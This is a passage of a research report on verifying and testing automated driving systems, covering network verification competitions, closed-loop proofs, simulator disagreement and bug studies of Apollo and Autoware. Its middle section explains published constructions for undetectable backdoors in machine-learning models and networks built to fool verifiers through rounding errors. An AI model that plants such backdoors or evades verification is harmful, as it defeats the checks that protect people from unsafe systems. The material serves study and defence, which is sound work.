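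Results on old problems can also overstate how well a new tool works. The ACAS Xu networks and properties have been public since 2017, so developers can adjust a tool until it does well on those 186 problems. Participants in the 2025 competition had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. This limits such tuning when the organisers can pick new images for each test, but the ACAS Xu problems are a fixed list. Some teams choose a different approach for each set, whereas NeuralSAT came fourth without any such tuning. The organisers list reducing tuning as a goal for future competitions.

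One set of problems rewrites known networks so that they compute the same function in a form meant to be harder to analyse. It draws on ACAS Xu and three other collections. PyRAT solved every original ACAS Xu problem but only 78% of this set, though the other collections may account for part of the drop. A tool's high ranking therefore does not guarantee the same success rate on a new network.

Participants also vote on which problem sets enter the main track, and the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24, one of them jointly with other researchers. This doesn't prove bias, and for some sets the team removed problems that its own basic method could solve easily. But the rankings measure performance on problems that interest verification researchers, which may differ from those that matter most to a car maker.

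### From a network to a moving aircraft

A correct proof about a network does not show how a vehicle will behave when the network controls it. The network and vehicle form a closed loop, in which the network's output changes the vehicle's position, which changes what the sensors detect, which changes the next output. A well-known example is TaxiNet, in which a network uses camera images to keep an aircraft near the centre line while it taxis.

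The first obstacle to proving that the aircraft stays on the runway is that the proof must cover every image the camera could produce in each position, and nobody can define that set directly. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generator, a second network trained to produce a plausible image for any given position of the aircraft. It joins the generator to the controller and analyses the two as one network.

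Ladner and colleagues describe the combined network, which also appears in the competition and has only four inputs. Two give the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, stand for changes in the surroundings that alter the image.

A closed-loop proof begins with a range of possible starting positions and headings. The verifier calculates every steering command the combined network could give for any state in that range and any value of the other two inputs. It then uses the aircraft's equations of motion to calculate the range of possible next states, and repeats the process from there. If none of the ranges extends beyond the edge of the runway, the aircraft stays on it.

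Loose bounds are a bigger problem over many steps than in a single calculation, because the excess carries over from each step to the next. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 2 degrees off course drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres in a second. If loose bounds allow for an error of 4 degrees, the calculated range must include a drift of 35 centimetres, and the next step starts from that wider range. After enough steps, the range could include the grass, even if the real aircraft would never come near it.

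Sydney Katz's team proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would not apply if a wet surface or a low sun produced an image unlike any of these. The researchers therefore also measured how well the generator reproduced the range of plausible images, but they estimated this from samples, so the weakest part of the argument still depends on testing.

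The proof also depends on the equations of motion, which must describe how the aircraft responds to steering at its taxiing speed. A strong crosswind, a worn tyre or a delay between the image and the command could make the equations wrong. Engineers can allow for such effects by widening the ranges, but the proof may then fail. If they leave one out, the conclusion may be false even though every step in the calculation is correct.

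The competition problems use the combined network for a smaller task, which is to check whether its output stays close to a simple linear formula within each region of the possible states. Where it does, engineers can analyse the aircraft's motion with the formula and an error margin, which is much easier than analysing the network. Nine tools solved all 60 problems and found that the formula was close enough in 59.

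### Proofs about numbers a computer cannot store

Most proofs treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds nearly every result. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can affect the answer. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

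Most verification tools have the same problem because they also use rounded arithmetic for speed. Reluplex measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee that they were correct.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors can make neural network verifiers give false results in practice. For a trained network, they efficiently found inputs that disproved the claims of a complete verifier, which should always reach the right answer. They also designed networks that caused false results from an incomplete verifier, which may fail to reach an answer but should never give a false one. They recommended that verifiers account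 for every rounding error, both in the network and in their own calculations.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that existing attempts at this remedy do not go far enough. A tool may allow for its own rounding and correctly bound the exact result, but the deployed program computes a rounded result that can fall outside those bounds. The rounding depends on numerical precision and the order of operations, which can vary between machines and even between runs. The researchers built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behaviour accordingly, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

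Those networks were designed to deceive, and a network from an honest developer is much less likely to turn a tiny rounding error into a dangerous output. A wide safety margin also helps. In the two-neuron example, the true maximum is 1, so rounding is very unlikely to push the output above a limit of 1.5 but could push it above a limit of exactly 1. For large networks, though, someone still has to show that the rounding error is smaller than the margin, and Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about deployed programs take far more computation.

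VNN-COMP's organisers changed the rules in 2026 for related reasons. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met a property's conditions only approximately, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The input must now satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but rival tools lose none as a result. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs extremely close to a limit, the verdict may still depend on numerical details.

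A developer who wants others to verify a network should release its weights and state the numerical precision, software and hardware used to run it. Researchers would still need evidence that the product in use matches what the developer released.

### Backdoors that weights do not reveal

A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's output by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some circumstances, publishing the weights would not expose the backdoor.

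"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to add a backdoor to a model. One works on any model and uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that an update comes from its real publisher. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Someone who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find one on which the altered and original models differ. This guarantee does not extend to people who can inspect the model, because they might notice the part that checks signatures.

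The other construction stays hidden even from someone who can inspect everything, including the training data. It applies to a type of model whose first layer consists of random numbers and where training changes only what comes after. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution subtly altered along a secret direction. Shifting an input in that direction changes the answer, but the numbers look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who does not know the direction. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for simple ReLU networks with random weights.

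This result requires that the attacker control how the random numbers are chosen, that the inspector have limited computing power, and that the mathematical problem on which the disguise relies be as hard as cryptographers believe. For the main construction, that problem is continuous learning with errors. The ReLU version relies on a different assumption. The proof does not cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, such as SMIRK's pedestrian detector, but such networks may still contain backdoors.

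The result also limits verification. A sound verifier could never prove that a backdoored model resists small changes to its input, because such changes trigger the backdoor. If the verifier could efficiently prove this for the clean version, comparing the two outcomes would reveal the backdoor. Since nobody can efficiently tell the two models apart, no efficient verifier can certify the clean one either.

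This is consistent with the successes with ACAS Xu, whose networks are small enough for tools to search exhaustively. A valid proof that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in a given region rules out any backdoor that would make it do so there. But a backdoor that affected only situations the ten properties don't cover would go unnoticed.

An organisation with the training code and data could avoid the second kind of backdoor by training a new model with random numbers it chose itself, and using that model instead. Publishing the random numbers would not be enough, because the attacker's numbers look genuine. This is a reason for developers to release training material as well as weights, but retraining only works for an organisation that can afford it and trusts the data.

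*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another defence, which removes a backdoor without finding it. The method works out the correct answer for an input x from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. For example, if the correct answers follow a straight line through zero, a user can pick a random r and subtract the model's answer at r from its answer at x + r. An attacker who tampered with x cannot predict either of these inputs, so the trigger is unlikely to survive. The guarantee requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function, and no such structure is known for whether a camera image contains a pedestrian.

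## Simulation tests of open driving systems

Because nobody can yet prove that a car with cameras will brake for every pedestrian, researchers run driving systems in simulators and look for situations where they fail. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and researchers don't need the developer's permission if the code is public. But the simulator also affects the outcome of a test, and it can be hard to tell whether the simulator or the driving system caused a failure.

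### How a search finds dangerous scenarios

Researchers start a search-based test by describing a scenario as a list of numbers. For a pedestrian crossing a road, the numbers might be the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. They set a range for each number, generate some random lists and run each one in the simulator. They score every run by how close it came to breaking a safety requirement, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.

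Scoring each simulated run by how close the car came to a collision is useful even if every run passes. Suppose the car misses a pedestrian by 6 metres in one run, 2 metres in a second and half a metre in a third. All three runs pass, but the search keeps the third scenario because it came closest to a collision. It then makes copies with slightly different numbers, such as a pedestrian who walks at 1.6 metres per second instead of 1.5, and runs those. After many rounds, the scenarios tend to move towards a collision if there is one to find. Researchers call this kind of method a genetic algorithm because it resembles selection and mutation in living things.

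Instead of searching for failures, testers can run a fixed set of scenarios chosen in advance, as SMIRK's developers did. Testing every combination of parameter values soon becomes impractical. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, which would take more than 11 days at ten seconds per run. A search may find failures in a few hundred runs, including failures at values that a fixed grid would skip.

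A safety case still needs the fixed set, because it shows which conditions the developers covered and lets them repeat the same tests after every change. A search deliberately concentrates on dangerous conditions, so the share of its runs that end in a crash does not indicate how often the system would crash in ordinary driving. If a search finds nothing, the system may be safe, or the search may have been too short or used a poor score. Developers can combine the two methods in the SOTIF process by adding the hazardous scenarios that a search finds to their fixed set.

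### Apollo's braking for pedestrians

In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021) used a genetic algorithm to test version 6.0 of Baidu Apollo in the SVL simulator. In their scenario, Apollo drives towards a destination while a pedestrian crosses the road from the right. The team included two of SMIRK's developers.

The search could change the pedestrian's path, the speed and colour of each road user, the weather and the time of day. It stored each as a number between −1 and 1. If the time of day could range from 7:00 to 17:00, for instance, −1 would mean 7:00, 0 would mean noon and 0.5 would mean 14:30. This lets the same algorithm handle metres, hours and colours without information about what each number represents.

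The researchers scored each run by adding up the car's distance from the other road users at every time step, then subtracting the length of the car's journey and 1,000 points for each accident. Lower scores meant more dangerous runs. The search repeatedly picked the lowest-scoring scenario from a small random group and changed it with a probability of 95%. The researchers allowed 200 runs of about ten seconds each, so a search took roughly half an hour.

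The search found twice as many collisions as random testing with the same number of runs. Its failing scenarios also differed more from one another. The average distance between the lists of numbers representing them ranged from 4.1 to 4.7, compared with 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing.

SVL sent Apollo the exact position of every object, which bypassed the learned components that normally detect people in sensor data. Despite the study's title, the collisions are therefore evidence about how Apollo planned and controlled its driving with perfect information, not about how well it detected pedestrians. Tests of this kind also miss faults that involve several parts of a system. *DriveFuzz*, which presents another simulator-based testing tool, explains that a perception fault may look harmless in isolation but make the planning software behave incorrectly.

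The exact positions also weaken the result on variety. If Apollo did not rely on images, fog or a red coat could hardly have affected its driving, yet two collisions that differed only in coat colour would count as different failures. The score is also questionable because it adds up distances over the whole run, so a pedestrian who stays fairly close throughout can score as more dangerous than one who is far away until the last moment.

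Many of the collisions did not happen again when Ebadi and colleagues reran the same scenarios with the same settings. They attributed this mainly to Apollo, which does not always respond the same way to identical inputs. They also noticed that the simulator became slower and less responsive over a long series of tests.

### The same scenarios in two simulators

PeVi, the industrial system on which SMIRK's architecture is modelled, detects pedestrians and warns the driver but does not brake. Researchers had used a search to test it in PreScan, a commercial simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) repeated the tests in Pro-SiVIC, the simulator that SMIRK uses, to see whether the results would be the same.

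The researchers made the PreScan and Pro-SiVIC scenes as similar as they could, with a straight road, no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right. But the standard pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, with different clothes and running styles, and mountains hid the horizon only in Pro-SiVIC.

The search varied five numbers and scored each scenario in three ways: the pedestrian's smallest distance from the car, the pedestrian's smallest distance from the area that PeVi monitors, and the shortest time to collision. The algorithm compared each score separately rather than combining them into a total. It preferred a scenario unless another was at least as dangerous on every score and more dangerous on at least one.

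The researchers ran 40 searches of 150 minutes each in each simulator and obtained 400 scenarios per simulator. All 800 scenarios ended in a collision or a near miss. The researchers counted a scenario as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. The totals were similar, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

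| Scenarios found in | Violations there | Of these, also violations in the other simulator | New violations in the other simulator | Same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 of 400 | 78 (34.1%) | 38 | 211 of 400 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 (89.8%) | 0 | 376 of 400 (94%) |

The last column is the sum of the published counts. Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. A small difference in how the simulators model movement could cause this. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres in half a second, so it may already have passed a pedestrian who reaches its path half a second later. In the other 45 cases, the two still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

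The simulators would probably disagree less often about ordinary scenarios than these figures suggest. A search selects scenarios because they are extreme in one simulator, so some are likely to be less extreme in any other. The disagreement is still a problem for developers, because the extreme scenarios are the ones a search reports.

The two sets of results also suggested different explanations for PeVi's failures. In PreScan, most violations involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC most depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi failed in every scenario where the car travelled at 72 km/h or faster.

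Time to collision was the least consistent of the three scores. When Pro-SiVIC's scenarios ran in PreScan, time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of the 400 scenarios. Borg and colleagues explain that a gap this large can mean that one simulator's sensor never detected the pedestrian, or that the pedestrian never came near the car. This matters for SMIRK because it looks for a pedestrian only after its simulated radar estimates a time to collision below 4 seconds. Anyone moving SMIRK to another simulator would need to check the radar step first.

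### Searching in several simulators at once

A failure that happens in only one simulator may be caused by that simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) therefore built MultiSim, a search that runs every scenario in two simulators (*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*). They tested three systems that keep a car in its lane using camera images. Each scenario was a road described by ten numbers, which set the angles and lengths of its segments. The car failed if it strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of the lane.

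MultiSim tests roads in two simulators and favours those on which the car does badly in both, to a similar degree. The researchers had three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, so they reran a selection of the failures five times in the remaining one. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time.

On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two other simulators to count as valid, while a MultiSim failure had to recur in only one. A fairer comparison is an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then runs each one's tests in the other. Its rate was 65%, though MultiSim found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures.

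The averages also obscure how much results varied between lane-keeping systems. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one system but only 25% for another. For that second system, 80% were valid with BeamNG and Udacity. A researcher with a new system would not know in advance which pair of simulators to choose.

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect in the driving system. The assumption is reasonable but may not always hold, because simulators can share weaknesses. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body.

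### A recent test of Autoware

Autoware Mini is a Python version of the open-source Autoware platform, and the University of Tartu runs it on an experimental Lexus. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Mini's braking for a crossing pedestrian in two simulators. CARLA models a lidar sensor and the physics of the car in detail. The other simulator, which comes with Autoware Mini, supplies the exact positions of objects and uses a much simpler model of the car's motion.

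The simple simulator was about 1.8 times as fast as CARLA. The Autoware scenarios included the pedestrian and another car cutting in. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of them, but mostly because the system passed in both. SimFusion learns from earlier pairs of runs which scenarios the simulators are likely to agree on, then runs those in the simple simulator and the rest in CARLA.

Some of the study's published agreement percentages conflict. The detailed figures for Autoware imply agreement of about 62%, which is the overall figure given for FrenetiX, the study's other driving system. The detailed figures for FrenetiX likewise match the overall figure for Autoware, so the labels are probably swapped. The detailed figures also imply that the simple simulator produced more false alarms than missed failures, but the text describes the opposite. On any of these readings, the simple simulator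 caught at most about a quarter of the scenarios that failed in CARLA.

The table gives the averages for six three-hour searches with the crossing pedestrian. A scenario failed if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

| Method | Scenarios tested | Failures confirmed in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 |
| CARLA only | 360 | 76 |
| CARLA, with a statistical model that predicts some results | 310 | 164 |
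| SimFusion | 410 | 247 |

SimFusion found the most failures, but it first needed paired runs to learn from, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware. It also missed some failures. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in CARLA, where 20% failed.

These totals count failures that recurred in CARLA, not faults that Autoware Mini's developers confirmed. The results for Apollo and the lane-keeping systems depend on simulators in the same way. Confirmation would matter because one defect can cause many failing scenarios. The pedestrian scenario has only three variables (the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross), so a single fault could explain most of the 247 failures.

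Some failures may be unavoidable collisions rather than faults in the driving system. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, so no system could stop in time for someone who steps out 8 metres ahead. A developer could rule out both this explanation and a fault in the simulator by tracing the failure to a particular piece of code. Researchers could also repeat some of the slower scenarios on a test track, using the Lexus and a dummy.

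### When the same test both passes and fails

A test is flaky if repeated runs of the same system in the same scenario sometimes pass and sometimes fail. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured flakiness in five combinations of driving system and simulator, using CARLA and BeamNG. Between 1% and 74% of the tests were flaky, depending on the combination and the requirement.

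In one example, a car avoids a bicycle in the first run and hits it in the second, and both runs look realistic. In another, the car drives normally in one run, but in a later run it leaves the road, enters a parking lot and crashes into a building. A tester might dismiss the crash into the building as a simulator error, but has no such reason to dismiss the collision with the bicycle.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeatedly ran 220 short routes in CARLA with TransFuser++, a leading research system. Of these routes, 43.6% were flaky, and avoiding collisions with other vehicles was among the requirements most affected. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. But the MetaDrive tests used a different driving system and simpler scenes without pedestrians, so the simulators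 may not explain the whole difference.

Small differences in timing and rounding are a common cause of different results between runs of the same test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists the physics engine, floating-point arithmetic, event scheduling and communication delays among the sources of this variation for a simulated robot. Game engines perform many calculations in parallel, so rounding errors can differ from run to run, and these differences can build up in a closed loop.

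*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and that the researchers discarded them when they built their dataset. Discarding flaky tests makes the data easier to use, but may remove the scenarios in which a system barely copes.

Running each test only once can also miss failures. If a scenario ends in a crash one time in five, a single run will miss the crash 80% of the time, and a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. When Amini and colleagues repeated each randomly chosen test and kept its worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. However, keeping only the worst result makes a simulator error more likely to count as a failure, so reporting the number of failed runs and the total number of runs is more informative.

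The repeats in SMIRK's driving tests changed every numerical value by up to 10%, so they do not show whether an identical drive would end the same way. This would be worth checking, because in the PeVi study the program connected to Pro-SiVIC lost about a fifth of the simulator's messages. The researchers therefore ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common measurements.

### How closely simulated sensors match real ones

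Even a perfectly repeatable simulator can be inaccurate. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that if the simulated world is easier than the real one, developers may have false confidence in a system that would fail on the road. They may also spend their time on failures that only the simulator causes.

A simulated camera creates an image from three-dimensional models of the road and everything on it, so errors can come from those models or from the simulator's imitation of a lens and sensor. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real recording with a similar simulated scene and point out differences in the vehicles, road markings, people and overall appearance of the image. They add that researchers have to investigate separately whether these differences affect how a system drives.

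To test whether simulator results hold on real roads, researchers can record a real drive, rebuild it in the simulator and run the same system on both. They can compare the images pixel by pixel, but a large difference in the colour of the sky may not affect a detector's output, while a small one in the outline of a leg may change it. Comparing the detections is more useful. It is better still to check whether the complete system gets the same pass or fail result in simulation and on the road, but this requires real driving, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

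Few studies trace the gap between simulation and reality all the way from sensor data through the system's behaviour and the vehicle's movement to safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap, and only 61 reported more than one of these four kinds of measurement. Even those 61 do not necessarily establish that a sensor mismatch changed a test's verdict. A single figure for how well simulated sensors match real ones would mean little, since the match depends on the sensor, the weather and the object.

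One of the three systems in the lane-keeping study came with a network that other researchers had trained in CARLA. This network failed consistently in BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, so Sorokin and colleagues had to retrain it on images from all three before they could use it. Its failure in other simulators is some indirect evidence that a network trained in simulation may not work with a real camera. The retraining also means that a test of "the same system" in a new simulator can be a test of a different network.

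Comparing simulators with each other cannot show which is more realistic. Borg and colleagues describe PreScan as stronger on mechanics and Pro-SiVIC as stronger on sensors, but they had no real drives to compare with either. They argue that if a system's performance does not carry over to a second simulator, expecting it to carry over to the road would be too optimistic. Nobody has published a comparison of SMIRK's performance in two simulators.

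### Open systems in closed or abandoned simulators

A driving system can remain public after the simulator used to test it becomes unavailable. LG suspended development of its SVL simulator on 1 January 2022, months after the tests of Apollo. According to minutes from the Autoware Foundation (2022), LG had moved its engineers to work that mattered more to its business and was leaving the foundation.

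LG left SVL's source code online, and LG's notice was still on the project's front page in April 2024. But the last release needs an LG cloud service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations, and LG did not plan to publish the code for that service. It promised only to try to keep the service running until at least the end of June 2022. Users later reported in *Cloud Service don't work*, a discussion on the project's page, that the service had stopped. One was in the middle of a master's thesis, and another had deleted their local files and could not download them again.

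Volunteers have since written a replacement, *SORA SVL*, which lets people run the simulator without LG's service. Some functions, such as uploading new sensor configurations, seem to have been only planned as of 2024. LG's licence also prohibits commercial use, so SVL was never open source in the usual sense. Anyone who wanted to repeat the Apollo tests could still find the search program and the code for Apollo 6.0, but would have to rebuild the environment around them.

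| Simulator | Systems tested in it | Access |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | PeVi | Commercial |
| Pro-SiVIC | PeVi, SMIRK | Commercial |
| SVL | Apollo | Source public for non-commercial use; development suspended in 2022 |
| BeamNG | Lane-keeping systems, FrenetiX | Free of charge or at low cost for academics, under its own licence |
| CARLA | Autoware Mini, TransFuser++ | Open source |
| MetaDrive | A simple driving network supplied with it | Open source |

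Commercial simulators cause difficulties even while their vendors support them. In the PeVi study, the vendors licensed the two simulators to different organisations and tied each licence to a particular computer, so the researchers could not run both on one machine. The researchers published their own code under a permissive licence, but repeating the comparison requires both simulators.

*Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS AD Testing* (2023) counted 181 simulators in the literature and named CARLA among the most popular. NVIDIA's *Which open-source AV platforms are best for teams* (May 2026) promoted the company's own AlpaSim as fully open source. An open simulator is safer for long-term research because others can maintain it if its developers stop, but openness does not make results repeatable, as the high rate of flaky tests in CARLA shows.

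Switching simulators takes work, however. Moving PeVi to Pro-SiVIC required a two-month research visit. Osikowicz and colleagues could not run TransFuser++ in MetaDrive without substantial changes, because MetaDrive's sensor models and data formats differ from those of the original simulator.

Developers can reduce this dependence by publishing detailed logs with their test results. If a log contains the position and speed of every road user at each time step, the sensor readings, and the commands to the car, others can recalculate the verdicts even when the simulator is no longer available. They would still need a simulator to try new scenarios.

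## Studies of code, requirements and documentation practice

Researchers can learn something about an open system without running it in a car or simulator. Public repositories record which faults the developers fixed and which tests they wrote, and the accompanying documents describe what the system should do. These sources give only indirect evidence of how a car will behave, but they cover years of work.

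### What developers fixed in Apollo and Autoware

Developers of open software usually discuss a change in a pull request, which others review before merging it into the code. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, used merged pull requests to identify bugs in Apollo and Autoware up to mid-2019. They searched the titles and tags for nine words, including "bug", "fix" and "fault", and found 766 pull requests. Two researchers separately read the code and discussion behind each one, then met to settle their disagreements. They identified 499 bugs.

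| | Apollo | Autoware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | July 2017 to July 2019 | August 2015 to June 2019 | – |
| Lines of code (C/C++ and Python) | 344,580 | 178,762 | 523,342 |
| Bugs | 243 | 256 | 499 |
| Bugs that directly affect driving | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Build errors | 15 | 66 | 81 |
| Crashes of the software | 24 | 29 | 53 |
| Bugs explicitly reported as safety or security problems | 3 | 2 | 5 |

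The driving bugs combine eight of the study's categories, including wrong speed, poor lane position and failure to stop. The split between the two projects was calculated for this report by adding up the published counts, as were the driving totals by cause and for perception below.

The two most common kinds of mistake by far were wrongly implemented algorithms (139 cases) and configuration errors (136). Seventy of the algorithm errors directly affected driving, compared with five of the configuration errors. Most configuration errors (79) only stopped the program from building. Still, configuration errors caused three of the five bugs explicitly reported as safety or security problems.

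The planning software, which chooses the car's path and speed, contained 135 of the bugs, including 90 of the 140 that affected driving. Perception, which detects and tracks objects, contained 83, of which 12 affected driving. Garcia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should study planning more, since most testing research had focused on object detection. Apollo's simulated collisions support this argument, because they happened even though the simulator gave Apollo the exact position of every object.

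But the count probably understates the problems in perception. None of the study's 13 types of cause covers a badly trained network. The "data" type refers to programming errors such as a wrongly defined data structure. If Apollo overlooked people in dark coats, its developers might retrain the network and replace one file, and a search for bug fixes could easily miss the change.

A study of openpilot did put neural-network bugs in their own category. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that Tang and colleagues collected 235 bugs from the project's pull requests, issue reports and online discussions. The largest group, at 31%, concerned the connection between openpilot and different car models, followed by planning and control at 26%. Openpilot has to work with cars from many manufacturers, so its developers face faults that are rarer in a system built for a few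 vehicles. The common bugs in one driving system are therefore a poor guide to those in another.

### Why a bug count does not measure risk

Autoware has about 1.4 recorded bugs per thousand lines of code, roughly twice Apollo's 0.7. The order reverses if only bugs that affect driving are counted, with 0.29 per thousand lines for Apollo and 0.22 for Autoware. Neither ranking shows which system is more dangerous. Garcia and colleagues warn that Apollo's developers may have put more effort into finding and fixing driving bugs. The totals also depend on the counting method. Excluding duplicate reports of the same problem reduces Autoware's total from 256 to 211.

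The study counts repairs, so it misses faults that nobody has noticed. A team that tests its software thoroughly will therefore have a longer list of repairs than a careless team with the same code. SMIRK's repository had no open issues in 2026, but it had been almost inactive for two years.

Risk also depends on facts that bug reports rarely contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to the situation, and whether someone could control it. Reports of the 53 crashes in Apollo and Autoware rarely indicate whether the car would have stalled, stopped or kept accelerating. Garcia and colleagues classed a bug as a safety or security problem only if its report explicitly identified it as one, and they believe that many of the driving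 bugs were also safety-critical. The figure of 1% therefore reflects how people write bug reports more than how many bugs could hurt someone.

To estimate the risk from one bug, a researcher would have to reproduce it, work out which traffic situations trigger it and find out how common those situations are. Garcia and colleagues planned to start by reproducing the bugs they had studied in a simulator. They expected it to be difficult to specify driving scenarios precisely enough to trigger each bug.

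Bug studies are more useful for designing tests. Engineers can check how good a set of tests is by planting small faults, called mutants, in a program and counting how many the tests catch. However, mutants do not always resemble the mistakes that developers make. Zampetti and colleagues (2022) extended the classification by Garcia's team to other open systems that control physical machines, partly so that engineers could plant more realistic faults, such as those involving sensors. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined Apollo and Autoware again, searching 1,331 bug fixes for recurring repairs. The most common patterns included changes to path planning, data flow and configuration. The study's dataset is public, so developers of automatic repair tools can try them on real mistakes.

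### Apollo's code, tests and trained models

ISO 26262 requires evidence about individual pieces of software as well as the car. Developers have to specify safety requirements for the software, verify each unit, verify the units again after integrating them, and test the software embedded in the vehicle. They also have to justify their confidence in their programming tools and in any software they reuse.

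Reused software is a particular difficulty for automated driving because much of it comes from the mainstream market and was not written for cars or any other critical use. *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (Tabani et al., 2019) therefore measures Apollo's compliance with many of the standard's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing.

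Outsiders can make an assessment like this only because the code is public, and they cannot cover everything in the standard. They can measure a function's complexity and check whether the repository contains a test for it, but they cannot tell whether Baidu has an unpublished verification plan. A missing document is therefore a gap in the public release, but not necessarily in the company's process. A good result would also not show that the SOTIF hazards had been addressed.

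Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, examined how the machine-learning models in Apollo 5.0 work with the rest of the program. They counted 28 models among about 620,000 lines of code. Four of these detect obstacles in camera images, and a developer chooses between them in a configuration file. Anyone who reports a result for "Apollo's obstacle detector" therefore has to specify which model they tested.

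Apollo's handling of traffic lights shows how much depends on the ordinary code around the models. Apollo first checks its map for a nearby light. If there should be one, a network finds it in the camera image, and a second network, chosen according to the light's shape, estimates the probability that it is red, yellow or green. If no probability exceeds 0.5, Apollo treats the colour as unknown. Further code can then correct the result using earlier observations, such as the colour a second ago. Tests of the network alone would not reveal whether the surrounding code corrects a wrong answer or whether a badly chosen threshold spoils a correct one.

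Peng and colleagues reported that Apollo generally lacked adequate tests. This is a serious criticism of a system that companies had already put on public roads, but it applies only to the tests in the public repository for one version. Baidu may have had other tests, and it has since released version 9.0.

The method Peng and colleagues used also casts doubt on AI Sweden's statement that Apollo's trained models are not available for study. They found the models by searching Apollo's source code for the file types in which machine-learning tools store trained networks, so anyone who downloaded the code, at least in version 5.0, seems to have received trained weights with it. The presence of model files does not show that Baidu released any training data.

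### How published requirements accumulate

People other than the developers can write safety documents for open code. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) is a public set of documents from a safety assessment of Apollo 7.0's perception system for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. It includes a detailed description of the road and a workbook with the hazard analysis and risk assessment. The workbook contains the intermediate results as well as the final safety goals, so readers can see how each goal was derived. Someone assessing another highway could keep the hazards that apply there and revise the rest.

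Requirements for pedestrian detection have passed through several projects. In 2020, Gauerhof and colleagues published requirements for a system that detects pedestrians at crossings. One of those colleagues, Richard Hawkins, later led work on the AMLAS guidance, which uses a similar crossing as its worked example. SMIRK's developers then adapted many of the 2020 requirements to emergency braking and added some of their own.

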